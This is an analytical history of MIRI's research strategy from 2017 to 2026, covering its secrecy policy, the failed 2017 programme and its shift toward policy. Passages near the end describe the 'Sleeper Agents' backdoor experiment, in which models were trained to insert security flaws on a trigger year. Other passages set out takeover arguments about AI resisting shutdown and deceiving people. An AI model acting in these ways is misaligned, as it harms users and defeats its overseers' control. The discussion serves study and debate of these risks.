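Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy without making computers more powerful. Computers round numbers off, so small errors build up in a long calculation. A program that uses interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number. To find the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it takes the root of each limit, about 1.9748 and 2.0248, and rounds them outwards to 1.97 and 2.03, so the true root must lie in between. If MIRI's results were like interval arithmetic, MIRI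 should spread them as widely as possible once they were easy enough to explain.

Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it cannot sort pictures of cats by itself and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. The mathematicians who first worked out the odds in games of chance could not have foreseen this. If a theory of alignment leads to new capabilities in a similar way, publishing it might do more harm than good.

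Soares did not know which analogy would fit and thought it very hard to tell in advance, so he favoured delay, possibly for a very long time. The decision depends on the chance of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a result does 1 unit of good if it resembles interval arithmetic and 5 units of harm if it resembles probability theory. If the chance of harm is 25%, the expected value of publishing is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, so MIRI should wait.

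The case for waiting weakens if AGI is close, because people then have less time to turn a result into new capabilities. If the chance of harm falls to 5%, publishing is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.7. Soares accepted this, writing that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's ideas were unlikely to affect capability research and would be useful mainly where they applied directly to deep learning. He kept the rule because people at MIRI disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came early.

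But a short deadline strengthens the argument from speed, so MIRI had some reason for secrecy under either forecast. One reader of Bensinger's post suggested that a person unsure whether AGI requires new fundamental insights could share such insights cautiously and still publish work that would help only with systems like current ones. Hubinger's exception fits this suggestion fairly well.

### The costs, and research above outreach

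Soares expected the rule to have substantial drawbacks. With less to show, MIRI would find it harder to attract recruits, judge them and raise money. It would get less criticism from researchers elsewhere, and they would get less help from MIRI. Keeping secrets would also take administrative effort and cause social difficulties. MIRI hoped to make up for some of the lost recruiting, and Soares was not very worried about slowing other researchers down, but he thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the remaining drawbacks. He also acknowledged that it was a real loss for the few outsiders who cared about the same problems, since they could no longer collaborate as easily.

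These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the rule years earlier. By 2018 it was less short of money and no longer thought outreach was what it did best.

The rule therefore rested on a ranking of activities, which MIRI stated more explicitly than it ever stated a ranking of problems. Direct research came first, writing it up clearly was "a secondary priority", and influencing the wider field was not an aim. Soares thought well-targeted outreach could be highly valuable. But he believed that outreach and field-building already made up a large majority of the research activity motivated by concern about AGI, so MIRI could add more by working directly on the core problems. This argument from neglectedness and comparative advantage does not imply that research matters more than outreach overall, so MIRI could reverse the order, as it did by 2024, without having been wrong about the value of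 either.

In practice, some outreach continued because the research needed recruits. In a November 2019 question session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said he divided his time about equally between technical work, mostly unpublished, and recruitment and outreach. MIRI ran eight workshops that year to bring promising people into AI safety, and planned ten for 2020.

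The rule looks more sensible if one accepts the ranking. Commenting at length on Bensinger's post, Ben Pace called secrecy by default a very bad strategy for building a field, but he thought it made a lot of sense for an institute that wanted only research progress.

### Donors, students and former staff

Donors had no good way to judge work they could not see. In December 2018, a reviewer who compared AI safety groups every year noted that MIRI had published almost nothing that year. The reviewer wrote that secret research might well be necessary, but that MIRI might also have produced nothing worth publishing, or its researchers might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets. Charlatans will take advantage of donors who trust every group that claims to have valuable secrets, but donors who refuse give honest groups a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas. The reviewer suggested that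 large donors could inspect the research and vouch for it, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

One defender replied that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work when it was public. Most of academia and industry ignored it, and the few people who engaged with it mostly could not see why it would succeed. A researcher with MIRI funding proposed that donors judge an organisation by its public output alone and treat secret work much as they treat overheads. Donors can follow that advice, but MIRI fares badly under it because its spending nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019 while most of its results stayed internal.

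The reviewer and the defender also disagreed about how far to trust MIRI's reports on itself. In 2019 the reviewer gave little weight to MIRI's admission of slow progress, because organisations differ so much in how optimistic they sound. The defender answered that a somewhat negative report is at least not obvious salesmanship. MIRI judged itself much more harshly a year later, which supports the defender's view.

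Other readers worried about people at the start of their careers. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the important discoveries might still be students, learning the subject from what MIRI publishes. He asked MIRI to release rough notes on an idea once it was confident that the idea was safe. A doctoral student working on corrigibility and mild optimization feared spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew, though he thought the policy might still be worthwhile.

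Maxwell said that at NASA, three teams independently write software to the same specification and the spacecraft follows the majority vote, since all three are unlikely to make the same mistake. He thought alignment could benefit similarly from independent teams. Secrecy helps keep teams independent, but the benefit comes from comparing their answers at the end, which they cannot do if one team keeps its answer private.

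MIRI was already cautious before it announced the rule. Anna Salamon recalled, in a passage that Soares quotes, how "paranoidly" MIRI had made sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Jessica Taylor, who led the 2016 agenda and worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the announcement, described the effects on staff in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She wrote that fear was a large part of why she had not said much in public before. By her account, researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, since the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

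One commenter thought it reasonable to keep clever ideas from the public, but not from colleagues who understood the danger. Taylor's account is also hard to reconcile with Soares's later argument that secrecy towards outsiders lets colleagues share ideas freely. When a defender compared MIRI's practice to that of mainstream organisations, someone replied that nobody would need MIRI if mainstream policies were good enough.

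A researcher on a later private project with Soares gave a numerical example of the worry. If sharing ideas has a 15% chance of greatly helping capability research whether or not the project succeeds, and success would do as much good as this would do harm, then sharing is justified only if the project has more than a 15% chance of success. The researcher added that people find it hard to tell 10% from 1% in such cases. As the project developed, the researcher had wanted it to become less private so that outsiders could give feedback.

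### The verdict of December 2020

Soares was still hopeful in December 2019, a year before MIRI changed course. In a statement for MIRI's fundraiser, he called progress slower than expected but steady, and said he felt less confused each week than the week before. For example, he might notice that three apparently unrelated problems all required order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "comes before". He was disappointed by how much time he had spent repairing his own concepts, but expected more exciting results reasonably soon.

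In its December 2020 update, MIRI reported "limited progress" in the research that had most excited its leaders. Soares wrote there that the project had largely failed, by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not claim that the theory was wrong. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in it and thought someone might rescue the work by finding out what had gone wrong. But rescue attempts took time from the search for better plans, and Soares thought the research was moving too slowly for the time left.

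| Year | MIRI's total spending | Reported state of the new research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | Just begun |
| 2018 | About $3.5 million | Nobody at MIRI expects it to end soon |
| 2019 | About $6 million | Slower than expected, but steady |
| 2020 | Just over $7.4 million | "Largely failed" |

The spending figures cover all of MIRI's work, and the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Even so, lack of money can't explain the failure. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It held no formal winter fundraiser, partly because it had no settled plan to present to donors. The record is also evidence against MIRI's belief that it could efficiently turn engineers' hours into progress, although an outsider can't tell whether the engineering or the underlying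 ideas fell short.

MIRI scaled the research back but did not end it. Some staff tried to save it, some moved to other experiments and some left. In its newsletter that month, MIRI wrote that it was looking for "new angles of attack". It might become a home for more varied approaches, commit to an entirely new one, carry ideas from the 2017 research into later plans, or combine these options. When a reader thought MIRI had also given up on agent foundations, an employee explained that the verdict did not apply to that work.

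After the failure, MIRI ranked its first choice lower but did not rank any other approach higher. Its leaders were still pessimistic about most alignment proposals and did not expect their next project to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

### The missing paper on tiling agents

In 2018 Soares mentioned one specific result from his time on the new research, a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an agent can approve an endless line of successors despite the Löbian obstacle. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

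The same month, MIRI told donors that this paper and the one on inner alignment would be bigger results than its other recent public work. The inner-alignment paper, "Risks from Learned Optimization", did come out, but the tiling paper is not among the write-ups that MIRI listed at the end of 2020. One reader had noticed its absence earlier and guessed that the result might have been less useful than Soares hoped. The proof may also have had a flaw, or MIRI may have thought it risky to publish. But Soares had said in 2018 that he was putting little time into papers, so he may simply not have written it up. Without the paper, outsiders have no finished result by which to judge the new research.

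### What the published work leaves out

MIRI published other research in 2020, and its favourites were Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Hubinger also compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Stuart Armstrong and three DeepMind researchers studied how an agent can manipulate the process by which it learns its goal.

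According to MIRI, the research it began in 2017 was its "largest focus" for several years, but someone who read only these publications would conclude that it worked mainly on embedded agency and on making machine learning safe.

Counting papers can greatly understate the effort spent on secret research. Suppose an institute has 20 researchers who each produce two results a year. Twelve work on a secret programme and release 1 of their 24 results. Six work on theory and release 6 of their 12, and two have an exemption and release all 4 of theirs. The secret programme employs 60% of the researchers but accounts for only 1 of the 11 published results, or 9%. To estimate effort from papers, a reader would need to know what share of its results each group releases.

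The test for release also affects which results outsiders see within each programme. MIRI looked for a specific safety benefit before releasing a result, so its published work probably leans towards results whose benefit was easy to name. It also leans towards the interests of researchers who, like Hubinger, insisted on writing in public.

A lack of publications is also poor evidence of failure. Suppose a successful secret programme has a 90% chance of publishing nothing in its first two years, and a failing one has a 97% chance. After two years without publications, an outsider who initially thought success and failure equally likely should lower the chance of success only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.97), or about 48%. Outsiders learned of the failure of MIRI's programme from MIRI's own announcement.

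For these years, MIRI's statements, budgets and hiring plans are better evidence of its priorities than its papers. They indicate that MIRI put more effort into the 2017 research than into agent foundations, which it also continued. They do not give the number of researchers on each, so outsiders cannot tell how much more effort the 2017 research received.

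## The move of technical research below policy, 2021 to 2024

After MIRI stopped treating its 2017 programme as its main hope, it spent two years looking for a better plan and explaining why it had not found one. In September 2021 Yudkowsky and a group of mostly anonymous invitees discussed what anyone could still do about AGI, and MIRI later published the transcript. Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he did not see how hard work alone could fix it. Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%, partly because he found it plausible that AI had advanced more since 1970 than it still needed to advance to reach AGI.

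That autumn Yudkowsky and Soares debated Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and others, and MIRI collected the exchanges as the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations". Three essays followed in the summer of 2022. In all of these texts, the two men ask which unsolved problems would lead to disaster, so the texts are better evidence of importance than an agenda whose authors chose topics partly for tractability.

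### The problems that Yudkowsky and Soares called decisive

Shah outlined Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Ngo in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either someone destroys the world with it, or the first builders use theirs to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act.
2. An act that large requires a system that foresees obstacles and finds ways around them.
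3. Training selects for systems that plan well, but does little to determine what they plan for.
4. Gaining power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so the default result is human extinction.

According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Practically-A-Book Review*, if people could stop careless AI builders without AGI, they could do it now, but Yudkowsky knew of no way to do so. His usual example of a pivotal act was using an AI system to build microscopic machines that melt the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. A system that can do this can also kill everyone, so its builders have to align it before they use it.

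Ngo was less sure that useful systems would have to be such planners. AI had already met several "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had expected. If that continued, he thought, AI might do a good deal of alignment research before it became dangerous.

In June 2022, Yudkowsky collected his reasons for pessimism in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He set a low standard for success, an AGI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He called the list poorly organised, so the numbering of its 43 points is not a ranking.

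Goals are harder to get right than abilities. When a system has a false belief, it makes bad predictions and experience corrects it, but a system can pursue the wrong goal very well without getting any evidence from experience that the goal is wrong. Researchers can also correct a weak system's goals when it misbehaves, but if a sufficiently powerful system failed, nobody would be left to try again.

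Ten days later Soares devoted an essay to one of these points, which he called "the sharp left turn". He expected that an AI system would at some stage begin to generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behaviour, which had depended on the conditions of training, would not carry over in the same way. He repeated the 2014 agenda's comparison with evolution and contraception, which people invented once they were clever enough.

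In July Soares reviewed other researchers' proposals in "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge". He thought most of them either assumed the sharp left turn would not happen or left the difficulty to a later stage that nobody had worked out. He did not expect the sharp left turn to be the only hard problem, but he thought far too few people were addressing it.

The next table pairs the main problems in these texts with their nearest relatives from 2014. The matches are approximate.

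| Problem in 2021–2022 | Nearest topic in the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|
| Alignment has to work the first time a system is dangerous | Error tolerance, in part |
| Abilities carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does | Ambiguity identification, in part |
| Training for an objective may not produce a system with that objective | None (subsystem alignment in 2018) |
| Nobody knows how to make a trained system care about things in the world instead of its inputs | Ontology identification, multi-level world-models |
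| Agents with almost any goal have reason to resist shutdown | Corrigibility, utility indifference |
| Nobody can read the reasoning of a trained network | None |

Corrigibility is far more prominent here than in *Embedded Agency*, which gave it one sentence. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets itself be shut down without trying to bring the shutdown about. He saw two routes to an aligned system. One is to give it exactly the right values, which he thought far too complicated for a first attempt. The other is to make it corrigible, which goes against the way a goal-directed agent reasons. These routes correspond to value learning and error tolerance, the challenges with the fewest problems listed in 2014 and the lowest progress ratings afterwards.

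Decision theory and logical uncertainty, which had filled much of the 2014 agenda, are missing from the table. MIRI had welcomed the discovery that programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by reading each other's code, but in 2022 this result returned as a danger. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He expected that if there were several superintelligences, they would cooperate with one another and leave people out, so playing them off against each other would not work.

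MIRI had always justified the missing topics as groundwork for understanding agents, and such groundwork would not normally appear in a list of fatal dangers. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that Yudkowsky had stopped caring about those topics. The list does show which failures he thought the groundwork had to prevent, and most of them concern the goals a trained system ends up with.

### The strategy update of January 2024

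In its strategy update, MIRI gave three objectives, which it had adopted during 2023:

- Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand far more about it.
- Communications: explain the situation to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy objective.
- Research: keep investing in several lines of work, some on alignment and some in support of the other two objectives.

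Malo Bourgon, by then chief executive, wrote that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. This reversed the order of 2018, when MIRI put direct research first and did not aim to influence the wider field.

MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It had also grown more pessimistic about its own technical work producing results in time unless policy gave the field longer. Until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution because the obstacles to an international agreement were so obvious. It still considered its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

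The update combines bad news about technology with good news about politics. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the models made some of its team more worried that developers might need little new insight to build a dangerous AGI. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, and one respondent said 52. Six years earlier, the researchers as a group had thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035.

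In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and MIRI was surprised by how reasonably non-specialists reacted. Hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind then signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In December, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

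Later in 2024, MIRI set out a communications strategy with the stated objective of persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Until those powers were willing, MIRI asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the laws, monitoring of computing power and procedures that a shutdown would require. Its main audience was policymakers and their advisers. MIRI decided not to organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because others already did both and neither suited its strengths.

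### What happened to the researchers

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time. Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure while raising its own money. They decided against both, and Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team continued as independent researchers.

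MIRI could have afforded to keep them. It estimated its spending for the year at $5.6 million and expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). The decision therefore reflects what its leaders expected from the work.

A reader of the newsletter asked why an institute that wanted a pause in AI development would not sponsor research to do during the pause. A MIRI employee replied in the comments under the post that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular". The employee still thought it was good that the team's research existed, and expected MIRI to sponsor other alignment projects, some that would help without a pause and some that would help only with one. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but concluded after talking to the team that the team would be better off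 setting its own agenda than staying in an organisation with little hope in its work.

MIRI closed a smaller technical project, the Visible Thoughts Project, that spring and reported the closure in its May newsletter. It had announced the project in November 2021, with more than $1 million in prizes, to collect stories annotated with the reasoning behind them. Developers could then have used the stories to train language models to display more of their thinking.

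Meanwhile, MIRI was hiring for a new technical governance team. The team had two members in April 2024, including Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, and Stewart reported plans for five to eight by the end of the year. The team would design the technical parts of regulation, especially measures that could still work as AI came closer to being smarter than people. It would also examine proposals such as responsible scaling policies, in which companies state what safeguards they will have in place before developing more capable systems.

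One of the team's papers, listed on MIRI's research page, shows how technical this work can be. An evaluation that finds a dangerous ability in an AI system proves that the system has it, but an evaluation that finds nothing may have missed an ability that a different test would reveal. Tests can therefore set a lower limit on what a system can do, but not an upper limit. A law that allows a system to be sold because it passed its tests needs an upper limit. MIRI had made a similar point in 2018 about testing agents, but here the purpose was to judge regulations.

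### Less important, out of time, or work for others?

Judging by its own texts, MIRI did not come to consider alignment less important when it changed strategy. In January 2024 it wrote that the situation was dire mainly because people's technical understanding of alignment was vastly below what they would probably need. In its communications strategy it wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that people should build them once they know how to do so safely. A halt serves this aim only if someone eventually solves alignment or creates minds that can.

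A calculation with made-up figures shows how policy can come first without alignment mattering any less. If researchers have a 1% chance of solving alignment if development continues and 30% if governments halt it, and a halt has a 5% chance of happening, the overall chance of success is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or 2.45%.

- A year of policy work that raises the chance of a halt to 6% adds 0.29 percentage points.
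- A year of research that makes success a tenth more likely in both cases adds 0.245 points.

Policy work comes out slightly ahead. But if a halt did not help research, and the chance of success were 1% with or without one, the policy work would add nothing. The calculation leaves out the value of living longer before a disaster, which MIRI would also count.

MIRI states that there is too little time. In its end-of-year update for 2024, it wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and in the wider field. It gave the same reason for parting with the agent foundations team. Soares had made a similar judgement in 2020 about whether the 2017 programme could succeed in time, but MIRI now applied it to the whole field.

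Soares and Yudkowsky go further, arguing that people should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence and that even a long pause might not be enough for today's researchers. They think people should first find ways to enhance human cognition, for example by running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, and leave alignment to the smarter minds that result. Bourgon reported that staff had different levels of hope in this idea, so it is not a position of the whole institute.

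The evidence that MIRI considered itself the wrong body for the research is weaker. Its verdict applied to every group, and it named no other that it expected to succeed. It did claim to be unusually well placed for public communication. It wrote that many organisations agreed with it in private but gave a watered-down message in public, which left room for someone to speak bluntly. MIRI had justified its turn to technical work in 2013 on the same grounds, that others were neglecting the work, but the argument now favoured public communication.

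One person at MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. The dissenter thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should hire more empirical researchers. They thought rigorous arguments aimed at government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies were scarcer than appeals to the public, and that MIRI might be uniquely able to supply such arguments. They also expected influencing the companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

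MIRI's capacity had also shrunk. According to a forum post by Roko, it had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022. Three years earlier, its research team alone had about 20 people. Most of the researchers had left before policy became MIRI's top priority, so the new strategy did not displace a large technical programme.

### Objections to the pessimism

Christiano answered "AGI Ruin" within two weeks, in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from people, and that many alignment projects avoid the important difficulties. But he thought Yudkowsky conflated the claim that people get only one attempt with a system powerful enough to kill everyone with the claim that they can learn nothing beforehand. Christiano thought the first might be true but did not imply the second, since people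 can produce small alignment failures on purpose and study them.

Yudkowsky had argued in the list that some problems will not appear in weak systems. For example, a system has no reason to try to overthrow its programmers until it could succeed, so its earlier obedience is little evidence of how it will behave later. This only partly answers Christiano, because experiments can still teach people about failures that do appear early, and they can test what a system does when it wrongly believes it could get away with something.

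Christiano also preferred an analogy to selective breeding, because evolution had no breeder who could watch the results and adjust the process. He thought that people bred for friendliness and obedience would probably be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour, and that with careful breeders the process might not break down until far beyond human ability. Soares's essay suggests the reply that such traits would hold only in conditions like those of the breeding. Both men therefore expect a breakdown at some point, but they disagree about whether it comes before or after AI systems have done most of the alignment research.

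That depends in turn on whether people can judge the research. Christiano thought checking a good idea was much easier than having one, while Yudkowsky doubted that people could tell a sound alignment proposal from a persuasive one. MIRI's history supports Yudkowsky's view. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers and MIRI's staff read the same papers and disagreed about whether they were worth much, although nobody was trying to deceive them.

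Critics have also pointed to language models. One reader of MIRI's communications strategy recalled MIRI's older stories about wish-granting machines that follow instructions so literally that the results are disastrous. The reader wrote that language models turned out to be helpful genies that "basically just do what we want". Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's later book for *Asterisk*, wrote that the most capable systems learn from human writing and so take in human values and ways of thinking.

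In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, speaking for themselves, replied to Collier that Yudkowsky's argument had never depended on how people would build AGI, because any system able to end wars or take people to the stars would be very hard to make safe, even if its builders had designed and understood every part. Companies instead grow their systems through training and understand them less. Yudkowsky has compared a language model to an actress who can play a drunk convincingly without being drunk.

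The analogy explains how a model could speak kindly without caring about anyone, but gives no reason to think this is usual. Evan Hubinger, who had by then moved from MIRI to the AI company Anthropic, tested a related possibility with colleagues in "Sleeper Agents" (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Because the researchers had trained it in deliberately, the experiment shows that a hidden bad policy can survive safety training, but doesn't show that one would arise unintentionally.

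By autumn 2026 the record of good behaviour looked less reassuring, and MIRI's posts cited "a series of rogue AI incidents". Such incidents weaken the claim that language models just do what people want, but they don't show whether a more capable system would kill everyone. A commenter on the fundraiser accused MIRI's defenders of conflating the two issues. The commenter wrote that AI might be unsafe without being lethal, since it might win a conflict and still make a deal with people, or it might have no goals of its own and act as a tool.

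In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) repeated a complaint MIRI's critics had made for years, that no observation before the predicted catastrophe could count against MIRI's theory. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the answer. Yudkowsky's usual reply is that endpoints are easier to predict than the path, just as anyone can be sure that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict any of the moves.

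A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy found this too easy, because a theory that predicts an outcome usually also predicts something that happens before it. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also predict where it will appear in the sky next month, even if the astronomer doesn't know its colour. Another commenter objected that people guessed from watching birds that humans could fly, long before anyone could describe a working aircraft. That example supports a claim about what is possible, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what will happen. People are confident in chess programs because the programs have already won thousands of games.

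The MIRI employee named some predictions that were coming true: AI systems develop unintended drives, deceive people, hack their tests and pursue crude substitutes for their goals. But Christiano and other less pessimistic researchers had also expected some of these. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already covered systems that cheat on their reward. The fulfilled predictions therefore support the view that alignment is difficult, but do little to show whether MIRI's degree of pessimism is more accurate than a milder one.

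One reader of MIRI's strategy update disputed its judgement of tractability, arguing that great conceptual advances, such as Darwin's, often arrive suddenly in fields that look hopeless, so present confusion is weak evidence about future progress. MIRI had allowed for this, writing that a breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction and that giving up would be a mistake. MIRI's record partly supports the reader, since logical induction overturned its low forecast for Vingean reflection within a year. But people would need several such surprises before a deadline that most of MIRI's researchers put within ten years.

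### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", or anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. This condition leaves room for a safe system built on other principles. The book continues their 2018 view that systems of the current kind would be too opaque to align, but it proposes a different remedy.

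That winter MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It gave this breakdown of its median budget for 2026:

| Area | Budget | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | $3.2 million | Communications and some governance work |
| Research | $2.3 million | Most governance work and the remaining alignment research |
| Operations | $2.6 million | Administration |

Research is about 28% of the total, but that share also covers most of the governance team's work, so alignment gets only part of it. MIRI described the alignment work that was left as "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", without naming a direction or giving a number of researchers. Its posts in 2026 include memos on whether anyone could unplug a self-sufficient AI and on China's willingness to negotiate, and an announcement of AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. None of them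 announces a new technical programme.

MIRI has therefore continued some alignment research without making any of it a priority again. Gretta Duleba, who had managed its communications, said after leaving in early 2026 that MIRI had never stopped this research, and that people would still need a technical solution because they would not want to halt AI research forever. She had taken up alignment research herself, on the work of John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies why different minds might arrive at the same concepts.

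Abram Demski stayed with the subject he had worked on at MIRI. In August 2024, a little over a month after losing his job, Demski (2024) explained his plans in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. His biggest priority was tiling agents, the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. This is the 2014 problem of Vingean reflection. He hoped to find conditions under which AI systems would want to keep their safe features, and to understand when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

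Demski still thought that confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was holding AI safety back. He did not think the shorter deadline made work on these concepts pointless, and he was also interested in using AI to speed it up. He also disagreed with some of his former colleagues about secrecy. Soares had argued in 2018 that researchers would move faster if they did not have to explain themselves to outsiders. Demski's impression was that private research had gone significantly slower because it lacked feedback, and he planned to hold more of his research calls in public.
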